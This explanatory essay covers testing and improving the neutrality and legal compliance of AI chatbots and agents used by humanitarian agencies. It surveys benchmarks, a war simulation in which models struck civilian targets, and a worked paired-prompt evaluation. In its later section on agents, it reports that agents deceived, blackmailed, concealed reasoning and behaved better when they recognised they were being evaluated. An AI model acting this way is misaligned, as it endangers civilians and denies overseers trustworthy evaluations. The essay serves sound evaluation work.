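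*From Principles to Practice – AI in Humanitarian Organizations*, a guideline posted on 16 November 2026 on ReliefWeb, OCHA's information service, addresses this gap. K-Pulse 360's *Guide CIRC* (2026), a short French news report, attributes it to the ICRC and describes it as a practical guide to building the four humanitarian principles into the design, deployment and use of AI. The ICRC's 2024 policy covers all AI, while this guideline concentrates on language models and agents. It builds on existing policies and gives practitioners the tasks of exploring, evaluating and improving a system's alignment, meaning how closely its behaviour matches the principles.

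To explore the chatbot's behaviour, staff in the invented town might spend a day asking it what refugees ask, in both local languages, and noting anything a commander could object to. To evaluate it, they would turn those notes into a fixed set of questions with a written standard for a good answer, and count the failures. To improve it, they would change something, such as the system prompt, and count the failures again. If the chatbot can also change records, they would have to check what it did as well as what it wrote. An agency that starts by rewriting the system prompt has no earlier count to compare with, so it can't tell whether the new prompt helped.

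### What AI companies' own rules say

AI companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and train the models to follow them. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should by default take an objective point of view and describe the significant positions on a disputed question fairly, especially those supported by reliable evidence. On moral questions it should generally give context without taking a stance, but say clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution compares its model to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people across political divides. By default the model should use neutral terms and not volunteer opinions on heated political issues, but not pretend that a question is open when the evidence is clear.

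These defaults overlap considerably with humanitarian neutrality. A model that followed either document could tell a soldier that killing prisoners is illegal, and would not have to pretend that nobody knows who crossed the border. But a general assistant asked who is to blame for a war should set out the competing accounts, while a helpline that did so would be repeating both armies' propaganda. Both companies let businesses adjust these defaults within limits, so an aid agency can ask for more restraint in its system prompt.

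The other half of neutrality is the rule against taking sides in hostilities. A system prompt cannot ensure this, because it also depends on what the company does elsewhere. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists contracts that the US Defense Department awarded in mid-2025 to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI for AI agents to support military work such as planning.

The wording closest to the humanitarian principle is in *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open model built by Swiss universities. One of its categories of harmful output includes "violating principled neutrality by taking partisan or harmful stances in global conflicts". The same category covers content that opposes legitimate aid, and a sample prompt is the question of why people should trust certain humanitarian efforts. The woman in the town might sincerely ask that about the agency.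 A model that learned to treat her question as an attack would protect the agency's reputation, which neutrality does not require.

### Tests against the law

The closest existing tests check models against law instead of the humanitarian principles. *From Rogue to Safe AI* (Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, 2025) used the ICRC's catalogue of 161 rules of customary international humanitarian law, which bind states and armed groups through established practice, even without a treaty. The researchers wrote 322 requests that plainly broke these rules, such as asking how to disguise fighters as civilians, and sent them to eight models from late 2024 and early 2025. Three other models voted on whether each reply was a refusal and whether it gave a reason.

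Refusal rates ranged from 88.8 percent for Mistral Large to 100 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models differed far more in how often they explained their refusals. OpenAI's o3-mini refused 99 percent of the requests but gave a reason for only 8 percent, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a reason for 80 percent. When the researchers added a system prompt listing what the law forbids and requires, the rate of explained refusals rose from 25 to 98 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 8 to 32 percent for o3-mini. With the prompt, Mistral Large refused and explained in 93 percent of cases. This is higher than its original refusal rate of 88.8 percent, with or without explanation, so the prompt must have prevented some harmful answers as well as improving the explanations.

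These models are long out of date, and the requests were blatant. Mavi and colleagues found more weaknesses with complex requests that used technical language or asked for code. Their refusal rate also counts only unlawful requests, so a model that refused every question about war would score 100 percent. An agency would need to test lawful questions too, such as how soldiers can distinguish themselves from civilians.

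Drinkall tested how models make decisions in a simulated war. In each simulation, one model ran all six invented nations through 14 rounds of an aerial conflict. Each nation could choose up to three of 30 actions per round. These actions included diplomacy, strikes on military targets, and strikes on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each went through 30 simulations, ten in each of three regions.

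Llama struck at least one civilian target in about two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini in about a sixth. Llama averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. If every nation used all its actions, each simulation contained 252 choices, so civilian strikes made up between 0.4 and 1.4 percent of them. An agent that makes hundreds of decisions can thus have a low error rate and still commit a grave breach in most of its assignments. The expected civilian harm per strike also rose from 16.5 casualties in early rounds to 27.7 in late ones. A test made of single questions would have missed this increase.

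The region made no significant difference to strikes on purely civilian targets, but Gemini chose 1.8 times as many strikes on infrastructure with both civilian and military uses when the same conflict was set in the Middle East instead of the South China Sea. The study is limited because the models were playing a game, their list of options included unlawful actions by name, and the casualty figures are rough averages from past attacks.

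In *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) put 1,124 questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to four chatbots, and experts judged every answer.

| | ChatGPT 5.1 | Grok 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Fanar 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld the right | 73.1% | 45.4% | 48.8% | 50.3% |
| Partly upheld it | 15.5% | 12.5% | 15.5% | 27.0% |
| Undermined it | 11.2% | 42.1% | 35.8% | 10.2% |
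| No usable answer | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 12.5% |

Fanar, a Qatari model, undermined rights least often, but it gave no usable answer to one question in eight. Of its usable answers, 11.7 percent undermined rights, a slightly higher share than ChatGPT's.

The chatbots seldom rejected a right openly. More often they used the language of science or efficiency to justify a bad conclusion, for example by citing differences between groups as a reason to give one of them lower medical priority. This matters for aid because such an answer sounds neutral and would pass a filter that looks for insults or threats.

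Some of the judgements are debatable. Grok and Gemini supported detaining, with court oversight, a person who had made credible death threats but committed no violence. Raad and colleagues counted this as undermining Article 9 of the Declaration. But Article 9 forbids arbitrary detention, and many countries treat a credible death threat as a crime in itself. The same people wrote the questions and judged the answers, so their reading of the Declaration affects both tasks.

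*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, which found that models accepted restrictions on rights more readily in an emergency, also compared eight languages. Models accepted restrictions more readily in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5 showed the largest difference between languages, averaging 2.8 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi on a scale where 5 means strong support for the restriction. Models also accepted limits on economic and social rights more readily than limits on political rights. This is awkward for aid agencies because food, housing and medical care are economic and social rights.

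### Why law is easier to test than a principle

These tests all start from a text that sets out what is forbidden. With 161 numbered rules, a tester can write a couple of requests for each one and decide beforehand which answers are wrong. Neutrality and impartiality are harder to test this way. Impartiality requires an agency to help the most urgent cases first, but it doesn't specify how much more urgent a case must be to justify a longer drive or a higher cost. Whether a reply takes a side depends partly on how a listener interprets it.

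Law also gives raters an authority outside the test. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) contrasts training on human preferences, which is based on what people on the whole want a model to do, with a test based on law, which measures whether a model recognises what it must under norms that somebody has a formal duty to uphold. Raters who disagree about torture can consult a treaty, but if they disagree about whether "the eastern authorities" is a neutral name for an armed group, the only authority is the agency itself, because the principles bind an agency only through the rules it has accepted.

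The advantage of law is smaller than the test scores suggest, because the tests cover its clearest parts. Mavi and colleagues used only flagrant violations. Drinkall treats strikes on civilian targets as a red line, but strikes on bridges and power stations as a grey zone. The legality of these grey-zone strikes depends on whether the civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, and counting can't determine that. This part of the law requires the same sort of judgement as the humanitarian principles.

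Obeying the wording of a rule isn't enough either. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, examines a proposal to design AI agents to obey the law. A system that follows only the letter of a law may choose the action closest to the forbidden one that the wording still allows. To follow the spirit, it has to work out what the law is for, which brings back the disputes about values that the law was supposed to avoid. A helpline chatbot told never to blame an army could comply and still tell a woman seeking help that "whoever did this to you" will face justice when the town is free, which implies that the army holding the town is to blame.

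Principles do not always lead to a single answer. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes research on the data used to align models, in which many cases were left unsettled because the stated principles either conflicted or favoured no answer. An agency can reduce this problem by turning a principle into narrower rules, provided it decides who will handle the cases that the rules leave open.

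### Three rules for a helpline assistant

The agency in the invented town might turn neutrality into these rules:

1. The assistant neither gives nor implies an opinion on who is right in the war or who should win. If someone asks, it explains that the agency takes no position because it works on both sides. It never describes an established fact as unknown.
2. The assistant gives everyone the same kind of practical and legal information in every language it offers, and uses the names on the agency's list for each armed group.
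3. The assistant gives nobody information or help that would be useful in fighting. It refuses openly, and still answers questions about first aid and the law.

*Beyond Preferences* (2026) evaluates written principles for AI before looking at any model's behaviour. Its criteria include generality, clarity and coherence, which it takes from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller. The three rules are general because they name no army. To check their clarity, the agency could give two staff members the same twenty replies and see whether they mark the same ones as violations.

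Making the rules consistent with each other is harder. Under the second rule, a woman who asks which road is safe is entitled to an answer, but the answer may reveal a checkpoint, which the third rule forbids. The agency needs to add an exception to the third rule for roads that civilians already use, and have staff handle doubtful cases.

### Two hundred pairs

Suppose the agency writes 200 pairs of prompts based on real questions and on the four requests about blame, war crimes, safe roads and military supply routes. In half the pairs the two armies swap places, and in the other half only the language changes. Two staff members who read both languages compare the replies.

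The agency has to define a material difference before anyone sees the results. It might count a pair of replies as materially different if one breaks a rule that the other keeps, or leaves out an address, phone number or warning that the other includes. Differences in length or politeness would not count. A yes-or-no judgement also helps reviewers agree. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, two people rating replies on a five-point scale gave the same score only 56 percent of the time, although they were seldom more than one point apart.

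Staff also send one prompt from each pair a second time, unchanged, to see how much the replies vary by chance. The results might look like this:

| Rule | Pairs | Material difference after the swap | Material difference when repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion on the war | 80 | 6 | 4 |
| Same information for everyone | 80 | 15 | 4 |
| No help with fighting | 40 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 200 | 24 (12%) | 10 (5%) |

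About 5 of the 12 points would probably have appeared without any swap, so the agency should not report that its assistant is biased in 12 percent of cases. That leaves an excess of roughly 7 points, or 14 pairs. With samples of this size, the true excess could plausibly be between 2 and 12 points. It is unlikely to be zero, since chance alone would produce such a large gap only once or twice in a hundred tests. But 5 percent may understate the ordinary variation. In the test by Abboud and colleagues, a trivial change to a prompt's opening line produced about two-thirds of the difference that swapping the countries did.

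The totals don't show which 14 pairs the swap affected, so staff have to read all 24. They should also check which army each pair favours. If the answers in 18 of the 24 pairs favour the same army, the assistant is probably biased towards it, because a split that uneven would arise by chance only about 2 percent of the time. If the pairs divide evenly, the assistant is inconsistent but not partisan. A commander with a screenshot may not care about the difference, but it affects what the agency should fix.

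The ten repeats that differed are also a problem, because they mean that two people who ask the same question in the same words have a one-in-twenty chance of getting materially different help. This doesn't favour either army, but one of the two people might not be given the clinic's phone number.

In this example, the extra differences after the swap come mainly from questions about ordinary information. Answers to questions about blame, where the agency feared trouble, differed only slightly more often after the swap than on repetition, which could easily be chance. The overall figure is therefore misleading, because real users ask about clinics much more often than about blame. If 90 percent of real questions fell under the second rule and 5 percent under each of the others, the rate of material differences would be about 18 percent instead of 12. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* explains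 that a score on a fixed set of cases can differ from the risk in actual use, and gives a limit on the gap that depends on how different the two sets of cases are.

Staff also have to mark each reply on its own, because a paired test misses any rule that the assistant breaks in the same way for everyone. For the rules on opinions and on help with fighting, the agency might decide that any confirmed violation means the assistant needs more work before launch. Even if staff found no differences in 200 pairs, the true rate of differences could still be 1.5 percent.

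After making changes, the agency should test again with new prompts, because the changes may have fixed only the answers to the original prompts. If the changes cut the rate from 12 to 6 percent, a second test with 200 pairs would have little more than an even chance of showing a clear improvement. Raising that chance to 80 percent would take about 350 pairs in each test.

### What the agency can change

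Since most of the failures concern practical information, staff should start with the documents the assistant consults. The clinic list may be up to date in one language and six months old in the other. Translating the current list would be cheap and could remove most of the excess failures. Even with vetted documents, the assistant can still pick the wrong one, as the asylum prototype for Turkey did, and vetting has little effect on opinions the model learned in training.

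The system prompt is the easiest way to deal with a model's opinions. Mavi and colleagues' results show that a paragraph of instructions can greatly improve one model's explanations but leave another's mostly poor. Such instructions can also do damage. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, a prompt that cast the model as a defender of government authority made it considerably more willing to restrict rights than one that cast it as a defender of individual freedom. Few agencies would write either prompt, but an agency that tells its chatbot to respect the local authorities might find that it also defends their curfew.

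If instructions don't work, the agency can switch to another model. The studies found large differences between models, but none was best at everything. Mistral Large refused unlawful requests least often but explained its refusals well. A Gemini 2.5 model struck the fewest civilian targets in Drinkall's simulations, yet Gemini 2.5 Flash undermined rights three times as often as ChatGPT in *UDHRBench*. The differences can be larger in languages with little text online. On questions in Zulu about restricting rights, one Claude model averaged 1.7 out of 5 and a Qwen model 4.3, although the translations were less reliable than for other languages. An agency therefore has to test each model it is considering with its own questions, in the languages it uses.

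Further training changes the model itself. In one method, a model drafts answers, criticises them against a written list of principles and revises them, and the developer then trains it on the revised versions. This could make an open-weight model behave more consistently than a system prompt can. But it needs engineers, computing power and good examples, and the agency's own records may not contain such examples. Haas (2025) warns in *How AI learns and what it misses* that data can embed blind spots in a system. An agency that has worked mostly on one side of a front line has mostly that side's questions on file. Training also can't keep a model up to date on facts that change every week, such as which roads are open.

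The agency could also have a second model check every reply before it goes out. Raad and colleagues built a checker like this for human rights violations, and it scored 89.8 percent against the experts' labels on a measure that combines missed violations with false alarms. Such a checker could catch a sentence that blames an army. It would be much less useful for catching unequal information, because it checks one reply at a time, and a reply with an old address looks fine until it is compared with the reply in the other language.

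Human reviewers also can't judge an AI system's neutrality if they read its replies in only one language. Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *An introduction to human in the loop* (2026) gives staff useful questions to ask about AI, including whether it compromises "our neutrality or independence" and whether an affected person can challenge a decision. To help staff answer the question about neutrality, the agency could translate a sample of real questions every night, swap the armies' names in some of them, and show staff the replies side by side.

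Handing a conversation to a person is most valuable when the rules conflict or a mistake could be fatal. The person can ask questions, call the clinic or speak to a commander. Handover doesn't help people who get a wrong answer that nobody recognised as doubtful, and it fails at night if no one is on duty.

None of these repairs is permanent. CDAC Network's *SAFE AI Framework* notes that agencies will be using different systems in a few years, and its technical assurance continues after launch, against a documented baseline. The agency could use the results of the 200 pairs as that baseline if it records the date, model version and exact system prompt.

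### What a model says and what an agent does

An agent's answers about right and wrong are a poor guide to its actions. Hernandez Delgado describes experiments that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which capable agents engaged in deception, blackmail and other harmful acts without explicit instructions. They often violated explicit prohibitions and concealed steps in their reasoning.

Such experiments show that an agent may not follow a norm while carrying out a task, even when its instructions contain the right one. They can't show how often an aid agency's agent would misbehave.

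Two of the tests based on the law of war included GPT-4o. It refused 98.8 percent of the unlawful requests from Mavi and colleagues, but it struck civilian targets in about a third of Drinkall's simulations. Refusing to help with a war crime is a very different task from playing a nation at war, so questions alone are not enough to test a model. If an agency's AI agent firmly says it would not give refugees' names to an army, that answer reveals little about what it would do with an urgent email from a ministry asking for them.

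Hernandez Delgado calls it "performative compliance" when a system learns to appear lawful under evaluation but behaves worse once oversight weakens. The concern is based partly on experiments in which models recognised they were being evaluated and adjusted their behaviour. Hernandez Delgado therefore combines tests of legal compliance with monitoring and restrictions after deployment.

The agency could test its agent by giving it a week of ordinary tasks on a copy of the database filled with invented families. One message would come from a supposed official asking for the names of everyone who arrived from a certain district. Staff would read the log to see which records the agent opened, changed or sent. They would need to repeat the test many times, because an agent may act correctly in nineteen runs and send the list in the twentieth.

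Limits on access are more dependable than the agent's judgement. Software outside the model can let the agent read opening hours and request a bed, but give it no way to export a list, delete a file or write to an outside address. The agent then can't send the names to the ministry itself, however persuasive the message is, unless it finds a flaw in that software. But limits don't prevent harm through permitted actions. An agent allowed to request beds could request them mainly for one community, and the agency would notice only by comparing the requests with each community's need.

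### Whether moral choice can be coded

Mukesh Kapila, who once led the UN's operations in Sudan, objects to the idea of turning principles into model behaviour. *Should we trust AI with humanitarian aid?* (Kapila, 2026) accepts that AI can make aid delivery more efficient but maintains that it "cannot be coded to make moral choices". As a reason to keep AI away from some decisions, this claim depends on several premises, some stronger than others.

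Aid surely involves moral choices as well as calculations. An agency could learn from better data how many families would miss out in each of two settlements, but not whether a fairer split is worth helping ten fewer families overall.

The evidence also supports the claim that nobody can write instructions that settle all such choices in advance. Even three short rules for a helpline conflicted over a question about a road, and *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* finds the same difficulty in the data that developers use.

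The argument also rests on the weak assumption that a machine can do only what someone has coded. Nobody codes a language model's answers one by one, and a model can respond sensibly to cases that no rule covers. In the kidney experiment by Hosseini and colleagues, the models judged patients' responsibility almost exactly as people did. Kapila could reply that this is imitation rather than choice. The more pressing problem for the agency is that a model that judges well may still act badly as an agent.

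The strongest premise is about responsibility. When an agency turns a family away, somebody should have to explain the decision, hear the family's objection and bear the consequences if it was wrong. A model can produce an explanation, but it can't be disciplined or sued. That would be true even if its moral judgement were perfect, so the premise doesn't depend on what can be coded.

The best reply to Kapila is that an agency does not have to code moral choice, because its staff make the moral choices when they write the rules, limit the AI agent's access and decide which cases need a person. The staff also answer for the results. Hospitals do something similar when doctors agree on a triage protocol and a nurse applies it. Annan, who favours wide use of AI in aid, likewise makes that use conditional on evidence, oversight and strict safeguards.

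This reply works for much of what a helpline does, but the assistant still has to recognise when a case needs a person. If the woman mentions her husband's surname while asking about a road, the surname may be the only sign that the journey could kill him, and an assistant that misses it will not alert anyone. The agency can test for such misses by sending the assistant a hundred cases like this and counting how many it fails to pass on. The agency can also remove the need for the assistant's judgement by having it pass every question about roads to staff, but people would then wait longer for an answer, and some might set out before it came.
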